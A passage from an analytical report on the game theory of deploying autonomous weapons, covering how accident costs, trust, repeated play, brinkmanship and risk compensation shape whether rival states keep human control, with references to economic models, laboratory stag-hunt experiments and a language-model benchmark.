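Accidents that happen only when both sides are autonomous can never produce a stag hunt, however bad they are. A government whose rival keeps human control chooses between R and T, and neither includes *b*. If *b* were 1,000 in the example, A would still get 5 by deploying alone and 3 by holding back. A larger *b* lowers only the payoff from mutual autonomy, and once *b* exceeds *x*, the prisoner's dilemma becomes chicken.

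This weakens the hope that fear of a flash war will keep both sides restrained. A flash war is mainly a reaction between two automated forces, so most of its cost belongs in *b*. The argument for a stag hunt depends on less dramatic accidents that one autonomous fleet could cause by itself, such as firing on a crewed patrol aircraft or repeating the same mistake along a whole border. One automated Patriot battery may have been enough to cause the 2003 shootdown near Karbala.

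Deploying autonomous weapons first brings only a brief advantage if the other side soon follows. In the chicken example, suppose A deploys first and B follows a year later. Over five years A gets 5 once and −1 four times, a total of 1, whereas mutual human control would have given it 15. If A expected B to follow, it would do far better to hold back. But B would hurt itself by following, since it gets −1 a year by deploying and 0 by holding back. A may gamble that B will give in, which would bring A 25 over the five years. The prospect of a mutual disaster therefore restrains A only if B can convince A that it would deploy in response, despite the harm to itself.

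*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario that leaves accidents out of the one-sided case in this way. The benchmark tests how language models behave in 1,535 short stories about AI risks, each built around a simple game. In the scenario, the defence minister of a mid-sized state and the state's main rival each choose between verifiable limits on lethal autonomous weapons and rapid deployment. If both sides deploy rapidly, they live with a constant risk of "autonomous misfires and miscalculation". If only the minister's side does, it gains a decisive edge in the air, and the story mentions no misfires.

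In this report's notation, *a* and *h* are zero and *b* is positive. In the story, a state is also less vulnerable when both accelerate than when only its rival does, so *b* is smaller than *x*. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, as Cobben and colleagues intended. Making the misfires worse would turn it into chicken. It would become a stag hunt only if the minister's drones could misfire when the rival had none, and if the likely consequences outweighed the advantage in the air.

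The story is not evidence that real governments face a prisoner's dilemma, because Cobben and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.1 write each scenario to fit a game chosen in advance. They had also asked it which of six games could plausibly fit each risk, and a risk that involved strategic choices matched about three on average. The same danger can apparently fit several games, depending on which outcomes the writer assigns the losses to.

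The benchmark's results suggest that turning a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt may not be enough to secure cooperation, at least among language models. On average, the 15 models chose the action that was best for both players together 47% of the time in prisoner's dilemmas and 57% in stag hunts. GPT-5.2 did so less often in stag hunts (31%) than in prisoner's dilemmas (59%). The games used different stories, which may explain some of the gap. A model's answer to a story is also weak evidence of what a defence ministry would do.

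*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) discusses a similar choice faced by competing AI companies, which can develop their systems responsibly or neglect safety. It lists two separate ways to strengthen the incentive to cooperate: lowering the payoff from exploiting a cooperative rival ("low advantage") and lowering the payoff when nobody cooperates ("shared downside"). For weapons, *a* creates a low advantage and *b* creates a shared downside. A low advantage makes cooperation more attractive when the rival cooperates, while a shared downside does so when the rival does not. A company or government that expects restraint from its rival will therefore be tempted to exploit that restraint unless the advantage is low.

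### When the second fleet adds little risk

No well-known paper derives these conditions for autonomous weapons. The closest, *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026), studies two players who each decide whether to start an AI system that designs a better AI system, which then designs a better one still. A player gains 1 by starting this process and nothing if only the other player does. Each process started causes each player an expected loss of *r*.

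In Conitzer's first version, the risks add up. Each process that starts adds a risk of *r* for both players, so *a* and *h* are both *r*, and *b* is 2*r*. A player that starts gains 1 whatever the other does, so *g* and *x* are both 1. This version cannot be a stag hunt, because *r* would have to be greater than 1 for restraint to be the best reply to restraint, and less than 1 for starting to be the best reply to starting. If *r* is ¾, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *r* is 1½, each player does better by not starting, whatever the other does. If *r* is ¼, both players prefer both starting to neither starting, because the total risk of ½ is less than the gain of 1.

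In the other version, a second process adds no risk. This could be because such processes either always end in disaster or never do, and nobody knows which. Then *a*, *h* and *b* all equal *r*, and the game is a stag hunt whenever *r* is greater than 1. Conitzer compares the players to two tenants of a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if the other did not, but once one has lit some, the other gains no safety by sitting in the dark. Conitzer expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two versions.

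*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In its model, a player who waits does not reduce the chance of a global catastrophe, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect how valuable the technology must be before a player deploys it. The same holds for weapons if *b* equals *h*. Once B had deployed, holding back would not reduce A's expected losses from accidents, so A would deploy even if it expected the accidents to be ruinous.

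For weapons, the risks probably add up, at least in part. Each fleet can misidentify targets by itself, so two fleets have more chances to start a clash than one. Their reactions to each other might make the total cost more than double. Suppose an accident costs both sides the same when only one side deploys, so that *a* equals *h*. The table then shows which values of *a* would give a stag hunt.

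| Cost to each side when both deploy | If *g* = 2 and *x* = 2 | If *g* = 2 and *x* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as *a* | Any *a* above 2 | Any *a* above 2 |
| 1.5 × *a* | Between 2 and 4 | Between 2 and 12 |
| 2 × *a* | None | Between 2 and 6 |
| 3 × *a* | None | Between 2 and 3 |

If the shared cost is below the stag hunt range, deploying autonomous weapons alone is worth the accidents, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma or chicken. Above that range, human control is best whatever the rival does. A larger cost can therefore end a stag hunt by making restraint even more attractive.

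If the risk at least doubles when both sides deploy, a stag hunt is possible only when *x* is greater than *g*. This is plausible for a state that mainly wants to avoid defeat. Such a state would gain some security from being the only one with autonomous weapons, but it might lose its independence if only its rival had them. The more it fears being defenceless, the wider the range of accident costs that produce a stag hunt, but the same fear also gives it a stronger reason to deploy whenever it doubts its rival.

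### Putting numbers on the cost

Five quantities determine the expected cost of accidents, at least in a simple model:

cost per year = *N* × *p* × (*D* + *q* × *W*).

*N* is the number of encounters between the rivals' forces in a year, and *p* is how much autonomy raises the chance of an unintended engagement in each one. *D* is the direct loss from such an engagement, *q* is the chance that it escalates into sustained fighting, and *W* is the loss from the resulting war. The formula gives *a*, *h* or *b*, depending on whose losses go into it and who has deployed. For example, if a country deploys alone and loses only a drone while its rival loses a frigate, *D* is small in the country's *a* and large in the rival's *h*.

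The cost of deploying alone equals the gain when

*q* = (*g* ÷ (*N* × *p*) − *D*) ÷ *W*.

Say that *g* is 2, the forces meet 100 times a year, autonomy adds one chance in 1,000 of an unintended engagement each time, the direct loss is 1 and a war would cost 1,000. The rivals then expect 0.1 additional engagements a year, or one every ten years, and

*q* = (2 ÷ 0.1 − 1) ÷ 1,000 = 0.019.

Deploying alone stops being worthwhile if more than 1.9% of unintended engagements escalate. At that rate, direct losses account for 0.1 of the total cost of 2, and the danger of war accounts for the rest.

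All these figures are invented, and the result is very sensitive to some of them. Each row below changes one input and leaves the others as they were.

| Input changed | Chance of escalation at which cost equals gain |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9% |
| Gain (*g*) rises from 2 to 4 | 3.9% |
| Encounters (*N*) rise from 100 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Added chance of an engagement (*p*) falls from 0.001 to 0.0001 | 19.9% |
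| Direct loss (*D*) rises from 1 to 10 | 1.0% |
| Loss from war (*W*) rises from 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.19% |

A government that found the formula too elaborate could ask a simpler question. When direct losses are small, deploying alone is a bad bargain roughly when

added chance of war per year > *g* ÷ *W*.

Here that is 2 ÷ 1,000, or one chance in 500 a year. A government would be in this position if it valued the military advantage at $10 billion a year and expected a war to cost it $5 trillion. The gain and the risk must be measured over the same period. If the rival would catch up after one year but the danger of accidents would last for ten, a government that compared only the first year's gain and danger would deploy too readily.

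The formula applies when autonomy only adds accidents to those that people already cause. If autonomy also changes what the accidents are like, the government has to calculate the expected cost with and without it and take the difference. Suppose escalation would cost 1,000, and crewed aircraft have 0.05 unintended engagements a year, each with a direct loss of 5 and a 2% chance of escalation. Their expected annual cost is 0.05 × (5 + 20), or 1.25. Autonomous drones have twice as many engagements, but each has a direct loss of only 1 and a 1.5% chance of escalation, so their expected annual cost is 0.1 × (1 + 15), or 1.6. Autonomy therefore adds 0.35, far below a gain of 2. Counting the full 1.6 as the cost of autonomy would make it look more than four times as large as it is.

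The gain can also vary. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of victory. For two rivals with autonomous weapons, a more decisive contest would raise *g*, so it would take more accidents to outweigh the gain. A crisis could have the same effect. If it multiplied both the number of encounters and the value of an advantage by five, the threshold would stay at 1.9%, because the added danger and the larger gain would cancel out. Restraint would become more attractive only if each clash were also more likely to escalate, or a war more damaging.

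Autonomy may also change the cost of a deliberate war. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a RAND School of Public Policy dissertation, uses a game-theoretic model of two major powers that confront each other over a third country. It concludes that autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving an attacker's prospects, reducing the economic cost of fighting and increasing its political benefits, though none of these effects is certain. Better prospects would raise *g*, and a lower economic cost would reduce *W*. If *W* fell from 1,000 to 500, the threshold in the example would rise from 1.9% to 3.8%. The features that make the weapons attractive could therefore make their accidents less of a deterrent.

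How bad the disaster is can matter as much as how likely it is. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates when an agreement between states on AI would be stable. It assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe without coordination, and that winning the race is worth at most 1.5 times as much as cooperating. The agreement then holds if a state that breaks it has less than a 74% chance of winning. These figures fit a calculation in which a catastrophe is worth zero, the same as losing the race:

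0.9 × 0.74 × 1.5 ≈ 1, the value of cooperating.

Without any risk of catastrophe the limit would be 67%, so on these assumptions a 10% risk makes little difference. But if a catastrophe were worth −5, the same risk would keep the agreement stable even if cheating guaranteed victory, because cheating would then be worth only 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.85. The limit of 74% therefore depends on the assumption that a state would be no worse off after a catastrophe than after losing.

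The evidence about escalation does not settle which side of the threshold real rivals are on. With the other numbers in the main example unchanged, the cost of deploying alone would be 0.2 if *q* were 0.1% and 10.1 if it were 10%, against a gain of 2. Two governments could agree about their weapons, their encounters and how bad a war would be, and still reach opposite conclusions because one thought that 1% of clashes would escalate and the other thought 3%. The first would put the cost at 1.1 and deploy against a restrained rival, while the second would put it at 3.1 and would prefer to keep human control if it could count on the first to do the same.

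## When each side would trust the other to keep human control

Two governments that both rate the harm from accidents at 3.1 are in a stag hunt, but each will still deploy autonomous weapons if it expects the other to. The outcome depends on how confident each is that the other will hold back, and on how confident it needs to be to hold back itself.

### How much confidence a side needs

In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (1993), van Damme and Carlsson describe a bet that pays $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and costs $90,000 if that person declines. Both people would gain if both accepted, but van Damme and Carlsson believe that many would hesitate even if they could talk first. Hesitating makes sense because the bet breaks even only if the other person has a 90% chance of accepting.

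Keeping human control is a similar bet. If *c* is the probability that A assigns to B keeping human control, A's expected payoffs are

from human control: *c* × R + (1 − *c*) × (S − *h*)

from deploying: *c* × (T − *a*) + (1 − *c*) × (P − *b*).

Since *g* is T − R and *x* is P − S, human control is better when

*c* × (*a* − *g*) > (1 − *c*) × (*x* − *b* + *h*).

The term *a* − *g* is what A gains by holding back when B also holds back, and *x* − *b* + *h* is what A loses by holding back when B deploys. The two sides of the inequality are equal when A's confidence is

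*q*\* = (*x* − *b* + *h*) ÷ ((*a* − *g*) + (*x* − *b* + *h*)).

*q*\* is unrelated to *q*, the chance that a clash escalates. With the payoffs used before (5, 3, 2 and 0), *g* and *x* are both 2. If all three accident costs are 3, A stands to gain 1 or lose 2, so it needs a confidence of 2 ÷ (1 + 2), or two-thirds. If all three are 5, it stands to gain 3 or lose 2, so it needs only two-fifths.

| *a* | *h* | *b* | *x* | Confidence needed |
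|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 86% |

In the fourth row, the restrained side suffers a little less from its rival's accidents, which helps as much as raising all three costs to 4. In the last row, the state greatly fears being the only one without autonomous weapons, so it must be almost sure that its rival will keep human control before it does the same.

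An equilibrium is risk-dominant if it is the safer choice for a side that thinks its rival equally likely to do either thing. Mutual human control is therefore risk-dominant when *q*\* is below one half, which means

*a* + *b* − *h* > *g* + *x*.

When the three costs are equal, each must exceed 4, twice the threshold for a stag hunt. In the earlier example with one extra engagement every ten years, this raises the required chance of escalation from 1.9% to 3.9%.

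Rivals with different payoffs need different amounts of confidence that the other will keep human control. The test then multiplies the two sides' losses from departing from each equilibrium, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. Mutual human control passes if the two required confidences add up to less than 100%. If A needs 67% and B needs only 20%, it passes, even though A would deploy autonomous weapons if it thought B equally likely to deploy them or keep human control. A state that needs high confidence can therefore still keep human control if its rival needs little.

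### How small doubts about the cost spread

The theory of global games gives one reason for a government to treat its rival's choice as a coin toss. In these games, each player sees the payoffs with a slight error and knows that the other does too. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) proved in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* that, with two players and two choices, the players must choose the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors shrink towards zero.

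Governments could easily misjudge how much harm accidents would do. Let *a* and *b* both equal this harm, and let *h*, the harm to a restrained side, be half as much. With *g* and *x* still at 2, a government deploys regardless of what its rival does if the harm is below 2, and keeps human control regardless if the harm is above 4. Between 2 and 4, the game is a stag hunt.

Each government's estimate is off by up to 0.1 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. A's estimate is 2.05, so it believes it is probably in a stag hunt. But it would gain only 0.05 from mutual restraint and would lose about 0.98 if B deployed, so it needs to be 95% confident that B will hold back. There is a 28% chance that B's estimate is below 2, in which case B will certainly deploy. A can therefore be at most 72% confident, so it deploys.

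B can work out that A deploys at 2.05, so B has reason to deploy at a slightly higher estimate, which gives A reason to deploy at a higher one still. Similar reasoning works downwards from 4. A government with that estimate is sure to keep human control, which makes restraint safer for a rival whose estimate is slightly lower. The two lines of reasoning meet at an estimate of about 2.67, where a government needs exactly 50% confidence that its rival will keep human control. It has that confidence because its rival's estimate is equally likely to be above or below its own.

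If the true cost is 2.4, both governments deploy, even if both are certain that they are in a stag hunt. Better intelligence about the cost would not help unless it removed each side's doubt about what the other believes. However small the errors in their estimates, each government has to consider what its rival would do if the rival's estimate were somewhat lower.

The full result requires that the cost of accidents could be low enough to make deployment the best choice whatever the other side does, or high enough to make human control the best choice whatever the other side does. If accidents always cost a restrained side as much as a deploying one, human control is never the best reply to deployment, so the reasoning cannot start from very high costs and work down. Both sides then deploy whenever the cost is below 4, and above 4 the theory allows either deployment or human control.

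Few governments reason through dozens of steps about each other's estimates, and Van Damme and Carlsson admit that Rousseau credited his hunters with much less rationality than their proof requires. The result also depends on both sides estimating the same quantity. In another version of the hunt, each of two hunters has a small, independent chance of meeting a hare. If that chance is 5%, they can still cooperate as long as a hunter who sees no hare values abandoning the hunt at no more than 95% of his share of the stag. Two governments estimating how destructive a war between them would be are closer to estimating the same quantity, while doubts about each other's domestic politics are closer to the hunters' independent chances of meeting a hare.

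### Greed and fear as separate motives

Accidents can make a government less willing to exploit its rival but more afraid of being exploited. In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008) separate these motives in a model of war. In each period, two armed groups choose between peace and a surprise attack. If both choose peace, each gets a benefit and the game continues, but an attack by either starts a war.

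If both know exactly what peace is worth, peace can last whenever neither group would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call that gain the predatory motive. Their other motive is preemptive, and it is the amount a group saves by attacking an opponent that is attacking too. When each group sees the value of peace with a small error, both motives matter. For two equally strong groups, peace then lasts only if

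predatory motive + preemptive motive < 0.

A negative predatory motive means that a group would lose by attacking a peaceful opponent, and this loss has to be greater than what the group would save by pre-empting. For autonomous weapons, the corresponding predatory motive is *g* − *a* and the pre-emptive motive is *x* − *b* + *h*. Putting these into the condition gives *a* + *b* − *h* > *g* + *x* again, although the model is about attacks rather than deployment and doesn't include accidents.

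The model's main result is that more destructive weapons can make peace harder to keep. They make war worse for an attacker, which weakens the predatory motive. But if they hurt the victim of a surprise attack even more, they also strengthen the preemptive motive. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that guns may destabilise a rivalry that nuclear weapons would stabilise, because near-total destruction leaves little advantage in striking first. The version published in 2010 also finds that the effect of more weapons can change direction.

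More dangerous accidents can have the same perverse effect. Suppose accidents become more harmful in every case, with *a* and *b* rising from 3 to 4 but *h* rising from 3 to 8 because the restrained side has crews within reach of its rival's drones. The confidence each side needs then rises from 67% to 75%. Greater danger favours risk dominance only if *a* and *b* together rise by more than *h*.

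Inequality can help because the stronger group has little to fear and the weaker one gains little by striking first, though the weaker group must keep enough weapons to deter an attack. An outside power can also help, even if it intervenes only after some delay, because a group that might be rescued has less to fear from an attack and so less reason to strike first. By the same logic, an ally that promised air defence to a restrained state might reduce *x* from 2 to 1. With accident losses of 3, that state would need 50% confidence in its rival instead of 67%.

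### When the rival may simply want the weapons

A government may also worry that its rival would deploy autonomous weapons whatever anyone else did. In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004), two governments decide whether to build new weapons, and each knows its own cost of building but not the other's. Both very probably prefer that neither builds, but even a small chance that one would build regardless can make an arms race certain.

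The cost of building could include the accidents a government expects its own weapons to cause, so a government that worries little about accidents would have a low cost. In an invented example, a government loses 10 if only its rival builds, and gains 0.4, before subtracting its cost of building, if it builds alone. That cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8.

A government with a cost below 0.4 builds whatever its rival does, and 5% of possible governments are like this. That creates a 5% chance of losing 10, which is enough to make every government with a cost below 0.88 build as well. These make up 11% of possible governments, and an 11% chance of facing a builder persuades the next group. The share that builds rises step by step:

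5% → 11% → 18% → 27% → 37% → 50% → 65% → 82% → 100%.

Both governments build, though there was a 90% chance that neither was the kind that builds regardless.

Baliga and Sjöström give an exact condition for this. Everybody builds if, at every level of cost, the share of governments below that level multiplied by the loss from being the only one without the weapons is at least as large as the level itself. In the example, half of all governments have a cost below 4 and the loss is 10, so the result is 5, which is more than 4. The process needs governments at every level of cost along the way. If the other 95% all had costs between 6 and 8, even the most willing of them would hold back unless it thought its rival was at least 58% likely to build. The process also stops if everyone knows what one of the governments wants.

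Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which talk helps, even though every government wants its rival to hold back, regardless of its own plans, and so has a reason to claim to be peaceful. If every government made that claim, nobody would learn anything from it. In their equilibrium, governments with high costs truthfully say they are doves, those with very low costs pretend to be doves, and those with fairly low costs say they are hawks.

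If both governments say "hawk", neither builds, because a government that meant to build regardless would have said "dove". If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both build. If both say "dove", neither builds unless one is pretending. Governments with fairly low costs of building are willing to say "hawk" because they care most about matching their rival's choice, and saying it lets them know what that choice will be. Since these governments no longer say "dove", fear can't spread through them from the few pretenders to everyone else. If governments that build regardless are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from 100% to nearly zero.

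Peaceful governments still run a risk, because a government that only pretends to be peaceful will sometimes arm against one that trusted it. Baliga and Sjöström prove that talks cannot remove this risk without making an arms race certain. They give the example of the 1935 Anglo-German naval accord, which limited Germany's fleet to 35% of Britain's and which Hitler did not intend to respect.

They also say that talk does not help in a prisoner's dilemma, or when the underlying problem is an imperfect warning system. Two governments might therefore convince each other that neither wants autonomous weapons, but talking would not remove the danger that a sensor would mistake a patrol for an attack.

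A promise is more credible if breaking it would hurt whoever made it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option is a public commitment that the government could not break without damaging its reputation. If deploying autonomous weapons first carried a penalty of 1, this would have the same effect as adding 1 to *a*. With accident losses of 3, the required confidence would fall from 67% to 50%, and the rival would know this. But Patell and Guest warn that a government's leaders and aims can change. A rival that believes today's leaders may therefore still doubt their successors.

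### When the choice comes round again

Rivals can also respond to what the other has done. Suppose A and B each keep human control until the other deploys, and then deploy for good. If A breaks the arrangement, it gets T − *a* for one period and P − *b* in every period after that. Let *δ* be A's patience, meaning how much it values a payoff in the next period compared with the same payoff now. A keeps human control if

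R ≥ (1 − *δ*) × (T − *a*) + *δ* × (P − *b*),

which is the same as

*δ* ≥ (*g* − *a*) ÷ (T − P − *a* + *b*).

With the usual payoffs and no accidents, the required patience is 2 ÷ 3, or two-thirds. If *a* stays at zero and *b* rises to 1, the required patience falls to 2 ÷ 4, or one half. Accidents that can happen only when both fleets are autonomous cannot make a single choice a stag hunt, but here they support restraint by making the outcome worse if the arrangement breaks down. Even a small risk of a flash war could therefore matter to governments that expect the rivalry to last.

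As in chicken, though, A has reason to fear retaliation only if B would deploy in response, so *b* must be no greater than *x* + *h*. In a related paper on defensive weapons, Chassang and Padró i Miquel use the same kind of strategy, in which any attack leads to permanent conflict, and point out that defensive weapons limit the possibility of retaliation. A state that could shoot down most of its rival's drones would likewise have less to fear from breaking the arrangement.

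The formula assumes that each side notices when the other deploys, and a period is the time it takes to notice and respond. If the minimum patience required is two-thirds, a period can last just under four years for a government that values each year at 90% of the one before. If the minimum is one half, it can last about six and a half years. If deployment goes unnoticed, no punishment follows, so a side that would gain by deploying alone does so in secret and expects its rival to do the same.

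Repetition does not remove the need for trust either, because a government that expects its rival to deploy in every period will deploy as well. The arrangement is risk-dominant over deploying from the start only if *δ* exceeds

1 − (R − P + *b*) ÷ (T − S − *a* + *h*).

This threshold is four-fifths with no accidents and three-fifths when *b* is 1. Both values are higher than the patience needed for the arrangement to be an equilibrium.

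This higher bar seems to matter in practice, at least among volunteers in experiments. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) summarises data from fifteen articles on repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Cooperation was uncommon when it was not risk-dominant. When it was risk-dominant, it became more common as the confidence it required in the other player fell.

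### What people do in laboratory stag hunts

Dal Bó and colleagues also ran their own stag hunts, two of which require the same confidence as the earlier examples. In each of 15 rounds, 70 students at Brown University played 16 different stag hunts at once with a new partner. They knew all the payoffs but could not talk to each other. At the end, the researchers paid them for one game chosen at random, at $35 per 100 points.

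| | Game requiring 67% confidence | Game requiring 40% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Points each if both cooperate | 90 | 90 |
| Points each if both play safe | 60 | 60 |
| Points for playing safe against a cooperator | 65 | 45 |
| Points for cooperating alone | 10 | 30 |
| Students who cooperated in round 1 | 44% | 74% |
| Students who cooperated in round 15 | 10% | 80% |

Mutual cooperation paid $31.50 in both games, compared with $21 for mutual safety. In the game that required more confidence, nearly half the students cooperated at first, but almost all had stopped by the end. At the final rates, two students paired at random would both play safe about 81% of the time in that game and 4% of the time in the other.

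Risk dominance poorly predicted how any particular group would behave. In a game that required only 43% confidence, cooperation rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another, though the payoffs were identical. Dal Bó and colleagues found similar variation when they reanalysed eight earlier experiments with 970 participants. By the eighth round, average cooperation ranged from 0% to 90% across the games in which cooperating was not the risk-dominant choice, and some individual groups reached 100%. *Coordination in stag hunt games* (Silva, 2024) proposes a different rule, based on how strongly each option stands out to the players.

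The 10% figure probably exaggerates how readily people give up. When Dal Bó and colleagues had another 134 students play one stag hunt per round instead of 16, cooperation was much more common, reaching high levels even in a game that required 62% confidence. The researchers could not fully explain the difference. Giving students five actions instead of two did not lower cooperation again, so the number of options was probably not the cause.

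States differ from these students in ways that could make cooperation more or less likely. Two rival governments face each other for decades and can negotiate, which should make cooperation easier. But they don't know the payoffs, and a mistake could lose them a war, whereas the students risked about $20. The students also had 15 rounds to learn what others would do, while a government that had once lost an advantage by holding back might not try it again. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how often governments would cooperate, but better evidence that people who all prefer the same outcome can fail to reach it, and that they usually do better when cooperating requires less confidence in each other.

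## Whether governments treat the shared risk as a cost

A shared risk of accidents restrains a government only if the government wants to reduce that risk. A government in a dispute may want a larger risk, because a danger that frightens both sides can make the other side back down.

### Danger as a bargaining tool

In a minor dispute, a nuclear power can do something that might lead to war by accident, and wait for its rival to end the danger by backing down. The American economist Thomas Schelling called this tactic "the threat that leaves something to chance" in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). It is more credible than a threat to start a war deliberately, which a rival would not believe because the war would ruin both countries.

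This kind of contest is called brinkmanship. The political scientist Robert Powell modeled it in 1988 and 1990 as a series of turns in which a state either gives in or lets the risk of disaster grow. A state's resolve is the largest risk it would run rather than give in. If each side knew the other's resolve, the less resolute one would give in at once and neither would run any risk. The danger arises because each side hopes the other will give in first.

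In an invented example, states A and B both patrol a disputed valley. If B withdraws, A gains 3 and B loses 3. Each would lose 100 in a war, so B ignores A's threats to attack. A then switches its border force to autonomous mode, set to fire on any drone that comes within 500 metres. If both forces stay in the valley, there is a 5% chance that an accident will start a war before the dispute ends.

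| B's response | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the valley | −5 | −5 |
| Withdraw | 3 | −3 |

B withdraws because losing 3 is better than an expected loss of 5. A gets the valley, and the accident never happens because the two forces are apart. B's resolve is 3 ÷ 100, or 3%, so it would have stayed if the risk had been 2%. The move is worth making if A thinks there is less than a 37.5% chance that B will stay.

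Concessions like this are part of *g*, the gain from being the only autonomous side. If the prospect of one raises *g* from 2 to 3, a lone deployer's accident cost, *a*, has to exceed 3 before restraint is the better choice. A more frightening weapon may also win more concessions, so a larger shared danger could raise *g* along with *a*.

A's tactic works only if A cannot easily undo it. If B stays, A expects to lose 5 by leaving its force in autonomous mode and nothing by putting its operators back in charge. If A can do that within minutes, its threat is weak, because B can foresee it and will stay. A could make the tactic hard to undo by sending its operators to the other end of the country, but it would then be stuck with the danger if it had misjudged B.

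The tactic also fails if B automates too. Suppose this raises the chance of war to 12%. Both sides now expect to lose 12 if neither withdraws. Each would rather withdraw and lose 3, but would most like the other to withdraw. This is like a game of chicken, in which A has no advantage. If A had expected B to respond this way, it would have done better to keep its operators.

The danger also can't frighten B if B doesn't see it. From a distance, a drone that waits for approval looks the same as one that doesn't. Ukrainian experts needed the onboard computer from a crashed Molniya to argue that the drone had chosen its own aim point. If B thinks the risk of war is 1% when it is actually 5%, B stays, and A runs the risk for nothing. A could announce that its operators are no longer in charge, but it could say the same if they still were. B has good reason to doubt such a claim, because if B believed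 it, A could get the valley without running any risk.

Leverage is also temporary. An army that keeps its border force automated for ten years risks an accident throughout, but it can extract a concession only while its rival has something to concede. Brinkmanship is therefore a reason to expect some governments to automate visibly in a crisis, before their rivals do, but a weaker reason for them to want accident-prone weapons on everyday patrol.

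A government can also accept a shared danger without using it as a threat. President Dwight Eisenhower let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion if they could not reach him, although he knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" might start a war. He kept the decision secret, so it could not have frightened the Soviet Union. *Safety Not Guaranteed* infers that he wanted a better chance of winning a war. On that reading, Eisenhower saw the danger as a disadvantage but decided that the better chance of winning outweighed it.

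### A race between states that fear disaster

The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* helps explain when governments make that choice. In the model, two states compete to be the first to use a new technology successfully, which would give the winner a decisive advantage. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about the technology and some chance of moving up a level in each period.

In every period, each state decides whether to deploy the technology and, if so, which version. The most powerful version it can build is the most likely to win, but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A version one level below that is weaker but safer. A state that reaches the top level has mastered the technology and can use it without risk. The race continues until one state wins or causes a disaster.

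In the model, winning is worth 0, losing is worth −*e*, and a disaster is worth −1 to both states. Here *e* is enmity, or how much a state minds its rival winning. It is always less than 1, so both states would rather lose the race than suffer the disaster. The model therefore assumes that governments treat the shared risk as a cost, and shows when they would take that risk anyway.

A simplified version with a single decision shows why a state that has fallen behind might do so. Suppose the laggard is sure to lose if it waits, which is worth −*e*. If it deploys now, it causes a disaster with probability *d* and wins with probability *w*. Otherwise its rival wins. Deploying is better when

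*e* × (*d* + *w*) > *d*.

If the laggard has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 30% chance of winning, it deploys when enmity is above 0.25. If poor technology reduces its chance of winning to 5%, it deploys only when enmity is above 0.67. A laggard with no chance of winning never deploys, because it prefers defeat to disaster even when enmity is at its highest.

In the full model, catching up can make the laggard either safer or more dangerous. A state that has caught up can get the same performance from a version it understands better, with perhaps a 1% chance of disaster instead of 10%. If enmity is high and the laggard was already willing to take the 10% risk, catching up reduces the danger. If enmity is moderate, the laggard would have waited, but catching up gives it a version it is willing to use, so the danger rises.

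In the model, more enmity either raises the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged. When there are several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues calculate the risk for the least dangerous one, so real rivals who failed to coordinate could face a higher risk.

Autonomous weapons fit the model imperfectly because a state that fields autonomous drones first does not stop its rival from fielding some the next year. In the model, a state that wins also prevents its rival from causing a disaster later, so a shared danger can give the leader a reason to deploy early. The findings about laggards do not depend on this feature, however, and also hold in a version where a disaster mainly harms the state that caused it.

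It is hard to tell from a government's actions how much it fears accidents. If a state losing a war rushed out a poorly tested autonomous drone, it might be indifferent to accidents, or it might fear them almost as much as it fears defeat.

### Safer weapons and bolder use

Making a technology safer can increase the total danger if people respond by using it more boldly, an effect known as risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that this can happen when competitors are holding back from the riskiest technology.

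One of its numerical examples begins with one state ahead and enmity at 0.3. When the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state tries it, there is an equilibrium in which neither state deploys anything until the laggard catches up, and both then choose the safer version. When the chance is below about 17%, the only equilibrium is for both to use the most powerful version they have at every stage. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make each attempt safer but the whole race more likely to end in disaster. Once both states are always deploying their most powerful versions, each further cut in the risk reduces the danger.

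Something similar can happen in a stag hunt between two states with autonomous weapons. With the payoffs used before (5, 3, 2 and 0) and all three accident costs at 3, two governments that trust each other keep human control and get 3 each. If engineers then halve the accident costs to 1.5, deploying alone becomes worthwhile, because the cost is now less than the gain of 2. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again, both sides deploy, and each gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. If the weapons caused no additional accidents, each side would still get only 2.

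Better engineering helps if the governments did not trust each other in the first place. Both would have deployed when accidents reduced each government's payoff by 3, leaving each with −1, so halving that loss raises each payoff to 0.5. Similarly, in the model of the race, safety research is more likely to reduce the danger when enmity is high, because highly hostile states may already be using their riskiest technology.

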